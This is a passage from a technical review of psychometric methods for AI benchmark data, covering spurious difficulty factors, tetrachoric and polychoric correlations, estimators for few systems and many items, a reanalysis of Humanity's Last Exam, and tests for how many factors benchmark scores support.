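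Testing more AI systems doesn't help, because these are the correlations in the whole population. Adding items makes things worse. Every additional pair of one hard and one easy item adds about 0.25 to the second eigenvalue of the phi matrix, while the second eigenvalue of the propensities stays at 0.36. The table shows the first two eigenvalues when half the items are hard and half are easy, with a loading of 0.8 throughout:

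| Number of items | Phi, pass rates 10% and 90% | Phi, pass rates 30% and 70% | Propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.04 and 1.38 | 2.87 and 0.84 | 4.20 and 0.36 |
| 20 | 5.29 and 3.10 | 8.23 and 1.45 | 13.16 and 0.36 |
| 100 | 23.9 and 12.9 | 38.9 and 4.96 | 64.4 and 0.36 |

With pass rates of 30% and 70%, six items no longer produce a second factor under the rule, but 20 items do. AI benchmarks often have hundreds of items, so even moderate differences in difficulty can produce a second factor.

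### What the straight line leaves over

The second factor appears because the linear model fits a straight line to an S-shaped curve. For a hard item in the example, the best-fitting line is 0.10 + 0.14θ. The last two columns below show the true chance of passing minus the line's value, in percentage points.

| Ability θ | Chance of passing a hard item | Straight line | Left over, hard item | Left over, easy item |
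|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | −18% | +18 | −32 |
| −1 | 0% | −4% | +4 | +3 |
| 0 | 2% | 10% | −8 | +8 |
| 1 | 21% | 24% | −3 | −4 |
| 2 | 70% | 38% | +32 | −18 |

The line even predicts negative probabilities for weak systems. More importantly, its residuals for the hard items are positive at both extremes and negative in the middle, and those for the easy items are roughly the opposite. All three hard items share this pattern, so they correlate more strongly with each other, and less strongly with the easy items, than the line predicts.

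A second factor proportional to θ² − 1 captures most of the pattern. The phi correlations can be split into the part that comes from the line, the part that comes from this curved factor, and a small rest:

- Two items from the same group: 0.22 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.36
- A hard item and an easy item: 0.22 − 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.11

The curved part changes sign because an item's loading on the second factor is proportional to its threshold τ times the height of the normal curve at τ. This loading is positive for hard items, negative for easy ones and zero for items that half the systems pass.

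An AI system's position on the second factor follows entirely from its position on the first. But θ and θ² − 1 are uncorrelated when θ is normally distributed, so the output of a linear analysis looks the same as if there were a second, independent ability. The problem also occurs with data that isn't pass/fail. Gibson's *Nonlinear Factors in Two Dimensions* makes the general point that tests with curved relations to the underlying dimensions need more linear factors than their content would require.

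### Difficulty factors and how to spot them

Psychologists have known about these spurious factors since 1941, when George Ferguson showed that items of varying difficulty need more than one factor even if they all draw on the same material. His result conflicted with factor analysts' definition of a homogeneous test as one whose correlations need only one factor. Within a few years, some were recommending that all such analyses use tetrachoric correlations, which estimate the correlations between the propensities. *The Factorial Analysis of Multiple Item Tests*, by the statistician D. N. Lawley, showed that scores on a set of whole tests of unequal difficulty also tend to produce a spurious factor, which depends mainly on the differences in difficulty.

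*Nonlinear Factor Analysis* (McDonald, 1967) allows the relation between items and factors to be curved. The analyst first extracts factors much as in an ordinary linear analysis, then checks whether some of them are functions of others. In 1974, McDonald and K. S. Ahlawat argued that "difficulty factor" is a misleading name because these factors are caused by curvature, not difficulty itself. If the chance of passing rose in a straight line with the factor, items with very different pass rates would still need only one factor.

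The problem was already well known when *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items* appeared, and the report opens with "Everyone knows that these correlations (phi coefficients) produce difficulty level factors."

Two simple checks can reveal such a factor. One is to compare the loadings with the pass rates. O'Connor's *Cautions Regarding Item-Level Factor Analyses* repeats the psychologist Ira Bernstein's recommendation to always compute the average response to the items that define each factor, which for pass/fail items is their average pass rate. If one factor has mostly high averages and another mostly low ones, the split probably comes from the distributions of the responses. A plot of each item's loading on the second factor against its pass rate gives more detail. Before rotation, the loadings in the six-item example are 0.35 for the hard items and −0.35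 for the easy ones. On a benchmark with a full range of difficulties, the loadings would decrease smoothly as the pass rate rises.

The other check is to plot the AI systems' scores on the first two factors or components. If the second is a function of the first, the points form an arc. In the example, a system that passes everything scores 2.9 on the first principal component and 2.8 on the second, one that fails everything scores −2.9 and 2.8, and one that passes only the easy items scores 0 and −0.7. If the second component were a real ability, the best and worst systems would share it and average ones would lack it, which is hard to believe.

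A loading pattern that follows the pass rates can come from a real second ability as well as from an artifact, because difficulty and content often go together in AI benchmarks. Competition mathematics, for example, is harder than everyday arithmetic and may also require different skills. The analyst should therefore refit the data with an item factor model. In the six-item example, the second factor then disappears. A factor that reflects a real second ability should remain, although it may look weaker because it no longer also accounts for the curvature.

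### Graded outcomes

With more categories, the steps get smaller and a line becomes a better approximation. Rhemtulla, Brosseau-Liard and Savalei (2012), in *When Can Categorical Variables Be Treated as Continuous*, tested how many categories are enough. They simulated 1,000 data sets in each of 480 conditions. The true model had two factors, 10 or 20 items, and loadings between 0.3 and 0.7. They varied the number of categories (two to seven), the number of respondents (100 to 600), the thresholds and the underlying distribution. They analyzed every data set twice, once as continuous data and once with polychoric correlations, which extend tetrachoric correlations to more than two ordered categories.

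With two categories, the continuous analysis underestimated the loadings by more than 10%. The bias shrank as categories were added and was always below 10% with five or more. Rhemtulla and colleagues therefore recommend the categorical method for fewer than five categories. For five or more, they recommend the continuous method if the sample is small and the thresholds are roughly symmetric.

A bias below 10% can still be serious in a large sample, where the estimates look precise. In one condition with five categories, 600 respondents and extremely lopsided thresholds that alternated in direction from item to item, the 95% confidence intervals for a loading of 0.7 contained the true value only 46% of the time. Alternating thresholds also made the continuous analysis fail the test of model fit too often. With two or three categories, 600 respondents and the least favorable settings, it rejected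 the correct model in nearly 60% of data sets instead of the expected 5%. The conditions with alternating thresholds are the closest to the six-item example, because half of its items are easy and half are hard.

The continuous analysis did estimate the correlation between the two factors nearly correctly in almost every condition. But each factor in this simulation had a mix of easy and hard items, so correlations within and between factors shrank by similar amounts. The result would not hold for a benchmark where one factor has mostly easy items and the other mostly hard ones. In the six-item example, that arrangement reduced a correlation of 1 to 0.31.

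The non-normal conditions in the simulation by Rhemtulla and colleagues probably provide little evidence about how well the polychoric method works when its normality assumption fails. *Notes on three VM-based simulation studies for ordinal SEM* (2019) re-examines how they generated the data for these conditions. They started with normal variables and transformed each one separately. As long as the transformation preserves the order of the values, cutting the transformed variable into categories is the same as cutting the original normal variable at different points, so the normality assumption still holds.

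Van der Eijk and Rose asked instead how often analysts would find too many factors. They simulated 2,400 data sets, each with 2,000 respondents and a single true factor. Each had 5, 8 or 10 items with five ordered categories, drawn at random from a pool of 27 items with widely varying thresholds. The table shows the percentage of the ten-item data sets in which two common rules gave more than one factor. The second rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data would produce.

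| Distribution of the factor | Eigenvalue above 1, Pearson | Eigenvalue above 1, polychoric | Parallel analysis, Pearson | Parallel analysis, polychoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55% | 6% | 36% | 5% |
| Skewed normal | 63% | 33% | 43% | 16% |
| Uniform | 11% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Two peaks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So using five categories does not prevent these errors when the items differ in difficulty. With a normal distribution and Pearson correlations, the first rule also went wrong more often as the number of items increased, in 2% of data sets with five items, 23% with eight and 55% with ten. The one-factor model tended to fit worse when the items differed more in average response and in skew, as the theory of difficulty factors predicts.

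Polychoric correlations helped with these two rules but not with tests of fit. In exploratory analyses, the tests rejected the correct one-factor model in at least 87% of data sets in every condition, whichever correlations van der Eijk and Rose used. This is weaker evidence against the polychoric method than it seems, because their simulated data did not quite follow the item factor model. The model adds random error to the propensity before the thresholds apply, but their simulation moved finished responses up or down by whole categories, with the same probabilities wherever the respondent stood on the factor. With 2,000 respondents, a test of fit can detect even a small discrepancy. Real AI systems won't follow the model exactly either, so an analyst who adds factors until the test no longer rejects the model may add too many.

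### The case for linear analysis

Linear analysis is fast, and phi correlations are easy to compute for thousands of items. They are also more stable than tetrachoric correlations, which can be very inaccurate in small samples. Suppose that 81 AI systems take two unrelated items with pass rates of 10% and 90%. On average, 0.8 systems will pass the hard item and fail the easy one, and there is a 44% chance that none will. If none do, the estimated tetrachoric correlation is 1, unless the software adds a small number to the empty cell. Phi can't exceed 0.11 for such a pair, so its errors are much smaller.

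Even with middling pass rates, the estimates are noisy. In the Northwestern University data, two items correlated at 0.43 as continuous scores. Cutting the scores into two categories gave a phi of 0.13 and a tetrachoric correlation of 0.20. The tetrachoric correlation corrects the expected shrinkage, but it can't recover the information that the cut removed from this sample. *Factor analysis of ordinal items* reports that linear estimates of loadings tend to be too small, while polychoric estimates may be too large when the data are severely skewed.

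The choice between Pearson and polychoric correlations therefore depends on whether bias or noise is the bigger problem. Brandenburg (2024), in *Factor retention in ordered categorical variables*, compared the two in a procedure that tests one eigenvalue at a time against simulated data. Polychoric correlations gave more accurate factor counts for pass/fail items with a sample of 500. Pearson correlations were the most accurate for items with four categories and similar difficulties. Few AI response matrices have 500 rows, and many have items that nearly every system passes or fails, so bias and noise can occur together.

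Robitzsch gives a more fundamental defense in *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020). He argues that simulations cannot settle which method is right, because most of them create categories by cutting up normal variables, which favors the method that assumes normality. That assumption is a strong one, since nobody observes the propensities or knows that they are normal. If half of all AI systems pass an item, the pass rate alone can't distinguish a normal propensity with a threshold in the middle from a skewed one with a lower threshold.

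*Factor analyzing ordinal items requires substantive knowledge of response marginals* (2022) accepts that the assumption matters, but argues that to estimate the correlations properly, researchers need to know at least roughly how the variables were distributed before they were divided into categories, or where the thresholds were. Nobody has this knowledge for most benchmark items.

Robitzsch's argument justifies using a linear analysis to describe the scores themselves. The phi correlations in the six-item example do have two dimensions, but the argument doesn't justify calling the second dimension an ability. A different assumption about the propensities might change the loadings somewhat, but it would not make a straight line a plausible description of an item that 90% of systems pass.

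### Saturated benchmark scores

Many analyses avoid pass/fail data by using each AI system's percentage score on a whole benchmark. These scores can take many values, but they still must lie between 0% and 100%, so their relation to ability is curved too. When most systems score near 100%, the benchmark is saturated, and large differences in ability produce small differences in score.

If some benchmarks saturate before others, their scores can create a difficulty factor, as Lawley's result implies. Imagine an easy and a hard benchmark that measure the same ability, and three AI systems spaced at equal steps along it:

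| AI system | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 0.2% | 50 points |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
| Strong | 99.8% | 50% | 50 points |

The first step appears almost entirely on the easy benchmark and the second almost entirely on the hard one. A linear analysis needs a second factor to describe this pattern, and the scores on that factor would form the familiar arc. An analyst might conclude that newer benchmarks measure a new kind of ability, when they are only harder.

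Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, build the curve into their model. They predict the score of AI system m on benchmark b as:

score = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ))

This is the two-parameter curve for a single item, applied to a whole benchmark. C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α reflects how widely the difficulty of its tasks is spread. Setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the units. The model was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variance on average.

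The research organization Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it rescales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The curve lets the index combine old benchmarks that recent systems have saturated and new ones that older systems could barely attempt. A ten-point step has the same meaning everywhere on the scale, even though it may change the score on a benchmark by 30 percentage points or by almost nothing.

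One alternative is to convert each score to log-odds, log(score/(1 − score)), which turns the curve into a straight line. But passing 99 of 100 items then gives 4.6 and passing all 100 gives infinity, so a single item can have an enormous effect. Ho and colleagues avoid this by fitting the curve to the scores directly. Where the curve is flat, many different capabilities predict nearly the same score, so a score there has little influence on the estimate.

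The curve can't restore information that a saturated benchmark never recorded. Near 0% or 100%, Epoch AI notes, a wide range of index values corresponds to almost the same score. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for a system to enter the general index. For a single-domain index, such as mathematics, it generally requires scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks. Difficulty estimates have the same problem when nearly every system scores close to zero on a new benchmark. The data then lie on the flat part of the benchmark's curve, and Ho and colleagues think their model tends to overestimate the difficulty.

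A logistic curve is also only an approximation of how the score on a whole benchmark rises with ability. If half the tasks were trivial and the other half extremely hard, systems over a wide range of ability would score about 50%, so the true curve would be flat where the logistic curve is steepest. Results for individual items would show this, but Ho and colleagues used averages because item-level results are not available for many benchmarks.

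## Fitting the model with few AI systems and many items

Item factor analysis estimates loadings, thresholds and factor scores from the response matrix. Several estimators can do this, but psychologists designed most of them for tests with thousands of test-takers and a few dozen items. AI benchmark results usually cover few systems and many items.

### From a two-by-two table to a correlation

One approach estimates the correlation between propensities for each pair of items and then factors the resulting matrix. Suppose that 100 AI systems take two items with these results:

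| | Pass item 2 | Fail item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass item 1 | 36 | 14 |
| Fail item 1 | 14 | 36 |

Phi is 0.44. To find the tetrachoric correlation, the analyst first gets the thresholds from the pass rates. Half the systems pass each item, so both thresholds are 0. The only remaining unknown is the correlation r between the two propensities. If r were 0, 25% of systems would pass both items, and if r were 1, 50% would. When both thresholds are 0, there is an exact formula:

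P(both pass) = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π)

The observed 36% gives r = sin(2π × 0.11) = 0.64. For other thresholds, a computer finds r numerically.

This estimate has a standard error of about 0.11. With 29 systems the standard error would be about 0.20, so a true correlation of 0.64 could easily come out as 0.45 or 0.85.

An analyst also can't use the table to test whether the propensities are normal. *Model Fit after Pairwise Maximum Likelihood* points out that a pass/fail item has only one threshold. For two such items, the analyst estimates two thresholds and a correlation from three free proportions, so the model fits perfectly whether or not the propensities are normal. Two items with five grades each have 24 free proportions and nine unknowns, which leaves 15 degrees of freedom to test the assumption.

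An empty cell is a more serious problem because it can push the estimate to 1 even when two items are unrelated. If the software adds a small number to the cell, the estimate depends mostly on the size of that number. For example, if three of 29 systems pass a hard item and 15 pass an easier one, including all three, adding 0.5 to the empty cell while keeping the totals fixed gives a correlation of 0.48, and adding 0.1 gives 0.74.

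The opposite error is just as easy to make. If two items are unrelated and five of 29 systems pass each, there is a 36% chance that no system passes both, in which case the estimated correlation is −1.

### Factoring the correlations

Weighted least squares takes the estimated correlations and finds the loadings that come closest to reproducing them. With one factor, the model implies a correlation of λⱼλₖ for items j and k. If r contains the estimated correlations and ρ the implied ones, the method minimizes:

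(r − ρ)ᵀ W (r − ρ)

The weights W give more influence to precisely estimated correlations. The output is the loadings and a test of fit, and the analyst estimates the factor scores afterwards.

In the full version, W depends on how the errors of all the correlations vary together. A benchmark with 428 items has 91,378 pairs of items, so W has more than four billion distinct entries. Diagonally weighted least squares avoids this by using only the variance of each correlation. A robust version called WLSMV also adjusts the standard errors and fit statistics. *Implementing alternative estimation methods to test the construct validity of Likert-scale instruments* recommends WLSMV for graded questionnaire items regardless of the number of categories. However, changing the weights doesn't make correlations estimated from nearly empty tables more accurate.

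The correlations in the matrix may also contradict each other. If item 1 correlates at 0.9 with both item 2 and item 3, then items 2 and 3 must correlate at 0.62 or more. Because the analyst estimates each pair separately, that third correlation could come out as 0.3. Some weighted sum of the three propensities would then have a negative variance, which is impossible. A matrix that allows a zero or negative variance is not positive-definite, and methods that need to invert it fail. Software can substitute the nearest valid matrix, but if many correlations contradict each other, this repair may affect the loadings as much as the data do.

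Pairwise likelihood, which Karl Jöreskog and Irini Moustaki proposed in 2001, avoids impossible correlation matrices because it estimates the loadings directly, and the correlations implied by a set of loadings are always consistent with each other. It chooses the loadings that make the two-by-two tables for all pairs of items as probable as possible. It still assumes normally distributed factors, and the computation grows with the square of the number of items.

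### Averaging over ability

Marginal maximum likelihood uses each AI system's whole row of results instead of pairs of items. Nobody knows the system's θ, so the method averages the probability of the row over all values that θ could have:

L = ∏ᵢ ∫ [ ∏ⱼ P(yᵢⱼ | θ) ] φ(θ) dθ

Here φ is the assumed distribution of ability, usually a standard normal. The method finds the item parameters that maximize L.

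In 1981, R. Darrell Bock and Murray Aitkin published a practical way to do this. Their algorithm replaces the integral with a sum over a grid of abilities and alternates between two steps. For example, the grid might be −1, 0 and 1, with prior weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If the current curves give a system at these abilities a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of passing each of two items, its chance of passing both is 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. The algorithm multiplies these chances by the prior weights and rescales the results, so a system that passed both items counts as 0.03 of a system at −1, 0.42 at 0 and 0.54 at 1.

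Adding up these fractions over all systems gives, for each ability level, the expected number of systems and the expected number of passes on each item. The other step fits each item's curve to these counts, as in an ordinary regression. The new curves change the fractions, so the two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

The grid becomes too large when there are many factors. With 15 points per factor, five factors need 759,375 points. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2017) repeats the usual advice against using this method for more than five factors. The bifactor model is an exception if its factors are uncorrelated. Once the general factor is known, each benchmark's items depend on only one other factor, so the large integral splits into small ones.

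The Metropolis-Hastings Robbins-Monro algorithm, which Li Cai introduced in 2010, uses random draws instead of a grid. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw factor scores for every AI system, favoring values that fit its results under the current item parameters.
2. Treat the draws as the true scores and calculate which change in the item parameters would raise the likelihood.
3. Make part of that change, and a smaller part in each later round.

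Because the changes shrink, the randomness of the draws averages out. The algorithm estimates the same quantities as Bock and Aitkin's and makes the same assumption about the distribution of ability. It can handle more factors, although Chen, Li and Zhang note that it is still slow when there are many.

*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) applies a related algorithm to AI systems, using the length of their written reasoning as well as their passes and failures. In simulations, the extra information improved the estimates of ability, slope and intercept. But the simulated data followed the proposed model, so the benefit in practice depends on whether reasoning length is related to ability in the way the model assumes.

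### Treating every ability as a parameter

Joint maximum likelihood estimates every system's factor scores along with the item parameters, instead of averaging over θ. It usually does this by fixing one set, finding the best values for the other, and then switching. This is fast and requires no assumption about how ability is distributed.

An AI system that passes every item gets an infinite ability estimate, though, and an item that every system fails gets an infinite difficulty estimate. The other estimates can also be wrong, no matter how many systems take the test. Suppose two items have a slope of 1 and their difficulties differ by 1. Among systems that pass exactly one of them, 73% pass the easier one. The method places all these systems halfway between the two difficulties. For 73% of them to pass the easier item, each difficulty must be one unit from their estimated ability, so the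 method estimates a difference of 2, twice the true value.

This bias shrinks as the number of items grows, which makes the method more attractive for AI benchmarks than for short questionnaires. Chen, Li and Zhang also limit the size of the parameters, so perfect scores get finite estimates. They fitted ten factors to 125,000 respondents and 500 items in under three minutes on a four-core computer. In their simulations with many factors, the estimates were about as accurate as those from marginal maximum likelihood, or better.

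They prove that the method recovers the response probabilities as both the number of systems N and the number of items J grow. With high probability, the average squared error in the expression inside the curve is at most a constant times:

√( (N + J) / (NJ) )

A longer benchmark can't make up for a shortage of AI systems. With 29 systems and 428 items, ten times as many items would lower the bound by only 3%, whereas ten times as many systems would lower it by 60%.

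### Variational inference

Variational inference keeps the assumed distribution of ability but avoids the exact integral. It approximates the distribution of each system's θ given the data with a simpler one, usually a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. The algorithm adjusts these approximate distributions and the item parameters together, seeking a high average log-probability for the observed results while keeping the distributions close to the prior. It also estimates the uncertainty about each system's θ, but often understates it because the approximate distributions are too simple.

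The algorithm can also stop at different solutions from different starting points. In their HarmBench analysis, Stewart and colleagues ran each fit from 20 random starts and kept the solution with the highest likelihood on the training data. For the two models they compared most closely, the starts gave almost identical predictions for held-out results. However, fits that predict equally well can still differ in their slopes and abilities.

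*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks instead. One network produces the AI systems' abilities, another produces the item parameters, and an item response curve combines them.

### AI systems as a sample

Benchmark results often cover many more items than AI systems. In Stanford AIMS Lab's LiveCodeBench example, 72 systems attempted 1,055 programming problems. With so many items, each system's ability can be estimated precisely, but each item's curve is estimated from only 72 passes and failures. Many result matrices also have gaps because different systems took different items. If the gaps are related to ability or content, counting them as failures can create a false factor.

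The systems are also not independent of one another. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analyzed MMLU results from 4,272 AI systems. About 98% were community-made variants, such as fine-tuned or merged versions of a fairly small set of base models. Suppose 100 systems form ten families of ten, and outcomes on an item correlate at 0.5 within a family. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the item's pass rate is about as uncertain as it would be with 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 18 independent systems. If the members of each family were identical, it would be as uncertain as with ten independent systems.

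Standard errors usually ignore the dependence between related systems. When Takayama and Shimizu calculate the uncertainty of an item's parameters, they allow the results within one system's row to be related but assume that different rows are independent. They warn that related systems can violate this assumption. Joint maximum likelihood doesn't assume that abilities are independent draws, but it still assumes that the systems' results are independent once their abilities are known. Two versions of one base model may violate this assumption by failing an item because both lack the same fact, whatever their general ability.

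The systems' abilities may not follow a normal distribution. A leaderboard might contain one cluster of small open models and another of large commercial ones, with few systems in between. Marginal maximum likelihood and variational inference usually assume normality. Xie and colleagues avoid this assumption by using joint maximum likelihood with bounds on the parameters. They also add a penalty that pulls a system's abilities in different subjects towards each other, which helps when a subject has few items. In simulations with 100 systems and 18 subjects, their method estimated subject abilities more accurately than fitting each subject separately.

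Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much these departures matter. They simulated response matrices under 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks. They compared marginal maximum likelihood, variational inference, a neural estimator like that of Zhou and colleagues, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws abilities and item parameters at random from their probable values. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle these benchmarks, but their rankings and item estimates could be unreliable when there were few systems or the abilities were not normally distributed.

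Some of these problems have no accepted solution. Preston Botter, one of Stewart's coauthors, published a list of eight open problems in 2026, and Stewart and colleagues cite it for two difficulties they faced with HarmBench. One is whether a graded model can recover its thresholds when some grades are rare and many systems are related. The other is how to compare developers item by item when each has only a few systems and those systems are not independent of each other. Stewart and colleagues had 21 systems from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

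### Slopes that grow without limit

When the sample is small, the estimate of an item's slope can be infinite. Suppose four AI systems have abilities of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and only the two stronger ones pass an item. With a difficulty of 0 and a logistic slope of 1, the probability of these four outcomes is 0.21. With a slope of 5 it is 0.84, and with a slope of 20 it is 0.9999. Every increase in the slope improves the fit, so no finite slope fits best.

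This happens whenever every system that passes an item is stronger than every system that fails it. With few systems, that can easily occur by chance. The item's difficulty is then uncertain too, because the step could lie anywhere between the strongest system that failed and the weakest that passed.

A prior on the slopes solves the problem by making extreme values improbable before the data come in. A common choice is a log-normal prior, under which the logarithm of the slope has a normal distribution, so slopes are always positive and very large ones are rare. If the logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the most probable log slope in the example corresponds to a slope of 1.28. If the same pattern held for 40 systems, ten at each ability, the slope would be 4.2, because the prior has less effect as evidence accumulates.

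In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested such priors on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. With the priors, the steepest items kept 68% of their discrimination in a second half of the sample, up from 28% without them. The priors also introduce some bias, because they lower the slopes of items that really are very steep.

### A study of Humanity's Last Exam

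Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight domains, such as mathematics, chemistry and engineering. Its creators kept only questions that language models of the time could not reliably answer. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) examined whether the domains measure different abilities and how well the benchmark separates AI systems of similar strength.

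They gave the 513 multiple-choice items without images to 37 AI systems, once each. They kept only the 29 systems with usable answers to at least 95% of the items, because the others returned many empty or unreadable answers. They also dropped 85 items that all 29 systems failed, since these couldn't show differences between the systems. This left a matrix of 29 systems and 428 items. Less than 1% of its entries were missing, and they counted these as failures.

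The systems passed 17% of the items on average, about the rate expected from guessing among six options. This comparison is rough because the number of options ranged from two to 21, but many of the passes may be due to luck. The model that Sharma and colleagues fitted has no minimum pass probability to account for guessing.

#### Estimation

Sharma and colleagues could not run a confirmatory factor analysis because the tetrachoric matrix was not positive-definite, so they fitted a one-factor logistic model by joint maximum likelihood. Depending on the random starting values, between 14% and 26% of the items had slopes above 5. They reduced these slopes to 5 before the later analyses. The item difficulties also shifted between starts, but the strongest systems and the ordering of the domains stayed the same.

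Capping the slopes after the fit is less effective than putting a prior on them during the fit. In this model, each item's influence on a system's estimated ability is proportional to its slope, and the abilities were estimated with the uncapped slopes. A few items with very large slopes may therefore have had a large influence, which could be one reason the rank correlation between estimated ability and plain accuracy was only 0.86.

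#### Four substitutes for a factor analysis

Sharma and colleagues replaced the confirmatory analysis with four statistics that don't require inverting the correlation matrix:

- **Clustering:** They ran a principal component analysis in which each item was a point described by its 29 outcomes. They then calculated how much of the variance in the first three components the domain labels explained.
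- **Residual correlations:** They subtracted the correlations that the general factor implied from the observed ones, and checked whether the remainders were larger for items from the same domain. They expressed the difference in standard deviations.
- **Domain abilities:** They estimated ability separately in each of the four domains with at least 50 items and correlated it with overall ability. The statistic is the lowest of the four correlations.
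- **Domain accuracies:** They calculated the rank correlation between the systems' accuracies for every pair of domains and took the median.

These numbers mean little on their own, because chance would create some apparent differences between domains even if the benchmark measured a single ability. To find out how much, Sharma and colleagues simulated hundreds of matrices with 29 systems, 428 items and one factor, using the estimated difficulties and capped slopes. They counted a result from the real data as evidence of separate domain abilities only if fewer than 5% of the simulated matrices gave one as extreme.

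They also simulated matrices with two or three domain abilities to see how often each statistic would detect them. The last three columns of the table show the detection rates with two abilities, one covering mathematics, physics, computer science, engineering and chemistry, and the other covering the remaining domains.

| Statistic | Real result | Average with one factor | Detected if abilities correlate at 0.9 | At 0.8 | At 0.5 |
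|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.035 | 0.031 | 37% | 79% | 100% |
| Residual correlations | 0.016 | 0.006 | 26% | 55% | 84% |
| Domain abilities | 0.81 | 0.82 | 9% | 21% | 74% |
| Domain accuracies | 0.43 | 0.68 | 13% | 26% | 80% |

The first three results are what a single factor would typically produce. The simulations show that estimation error alone explains the correlation of 0.81 between ability in one domain and overall ability, so this correlation is not evidence of a partly separate skill. The clustering result is the strongest evidence for a single factor, because this statistic would usually have detected two abilities that correlate at 0.8 or less, though it would usually have missed two that correlate at 0.9.

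The domain accuracies contradict the one-factor model, since only 0.6% of the matrices simulated from that model had a median correlation as low as 0.43. Domain abilities that correlate at 0.5 or 0.6 typically produce this value, but the clustering statistic would almost certainly have detected such abilities. The systems' rankings therefore vary between domains for some reason that neither the one-factor model nor the simulated domain abilities capture.

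Related systems might be part of the explanation. The 37 systems included three sizes of GPT-4.1 and three successive versions of Claude Opus, but the simulations drew every system independently. Real results for 29 partly related systems probably vary more than the simulated ones, so the 0.6% may overstate the evidence against a single factor.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that one general reasoning factor dominates this part of the benchmark. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the domain labels do not correspond to clearly separate abilities. As they acknowledge, statistics based on domains can't detect a factor that spans several domains, such as skill at eliminating wrong options.

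#### The missing constant

To compute residual correlations, Sharma and colleagues converted logistic slopes to loadings without first dividing by 1.702. For two items with the median slope of 1.49, this gives an implied correlation of 0.69 instead of 0.43. Subtracting implied correlations that are too large makes the residuals too negative. The residuals averaged −0.462 within domains and −0.466 between them. Part of this bias would remain after dividing by 1.702, because the observed correlations were phi correlations, which are smaller than correlations between the underlying propensities.

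The simulations limit the harm because the analysis of every simulated matrix included the same conversion, which shifted the real and simulated residuals in much the same way. The comparison between them is therefore still fair, and the detection rates reflect any loss of sensitivity. But the simulations can't correct the loadings, so the loadings aren't a sound basis for calculating how much variance the general factor explains.

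#### Precision among the strongest systems

The benchmark's precision, measured as the sum of its items' Fisher information, was highest at an ability of θ = −0.35. The middle 80% of the systems had abilities between −1.14 and −0.26, and Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest estimated abilities. Precision fell sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest systems were. Differences in score between such systems may therefore be mostly noise, even though the questions are very hard.

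Hard questions can still be uninformative about strong systems if success on them depends little on ability. In this sample, extremely difficult items tended to have shallow slopes. Engineering had the largest share of its information above 0, at 69%, but supplied only 18 of the 428 items.

The exact shape of the precision curve is uncertain because it depends heavily on the slopes that Sharma and colleagues had to cap. Information is proportional to the square of the slope, so an item at the cap contributes up to 6.25, compared with up to 0.56 for an item with the median slope. A capped item also contributes only over a narrow range, with its information falling to 3% of the maximum one unit away from its difficulty. The peak of the curve also moved when the random starting values changed. A loss of precision at the top is plausible with so few strong systems in the sample, but estimating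 its size would require a larger sample and a fit with priors on the slopes.

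## How many factors AI benchmark results support

Adding factors to a model never worsens its fit to the same data, provided that the software finds the best solution, so a good fit alone can't show how many factors there are. The usual tests for the number of factors have different null hypotheses, and some claims about AI benchmarks rely on a test whose null hypothesis doesn't match the claim.

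### Tests for the number of factors

Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, compares each factor's eigenvalue with the eigenvalues of the same rank in simulated tables of the same size whose items are unrelated. It keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than, for example, 95% of the simulated ones. The null hypothesis is that the real items have nothing in common. This guards against chance correlations, which can be large when there are few AI systems. If 81 systems took 398 unrelated items, the largest eigenvalue would be about 10, compared with 1 if the number of systems were unlimited.

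A second eigenvalue above the cut-off may be only a difficulty factor. If 398 items all load 0.8 on a single factor, and half have a pass rate of 30% and the other half 70%, the second eigenvalue of their phi correlation matrix is about 18, even in an unlimited sample. To test whether one factor is enough, an analyst has to simulate data from a one-factor model with realistic item difficulties, as Sharma and colleagues did for Humanity's Last Exam.

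Tests of fit start from the opposite null hypothesis, that a model with a given number of factors is exactly right. The χ² statistic measures how far the observed correlations are from those the model implies. Kearns, for example, fitted five factors to the transformed scores of 4,395 AI systems on 19 tasks. If the model were exactly right, χ² would be about 86, its number of degrees of freedom. It was 1,547. In such a large sample even trivial errors lead to rejection, so analysts usually look at the size of the misfit instead:

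RMSEA = √( (χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)) )

For this model the result is 0.062. By convention, values up to 0.10 are acceptable and values up to 0.06 are excellent. Another index, the CFI, is the share of misfit that the factors remove from a baseline model in which all variables are uncorrelated. A CFI of 0.90 counts as acceptable and 0.95 as excellent. Hardy and colleagues point out that researchers calibrated such cut-offs on samples of 200 to 500 with fewer than 30 variables, so the cut-offs are only a rough guide for AI leaderboards.

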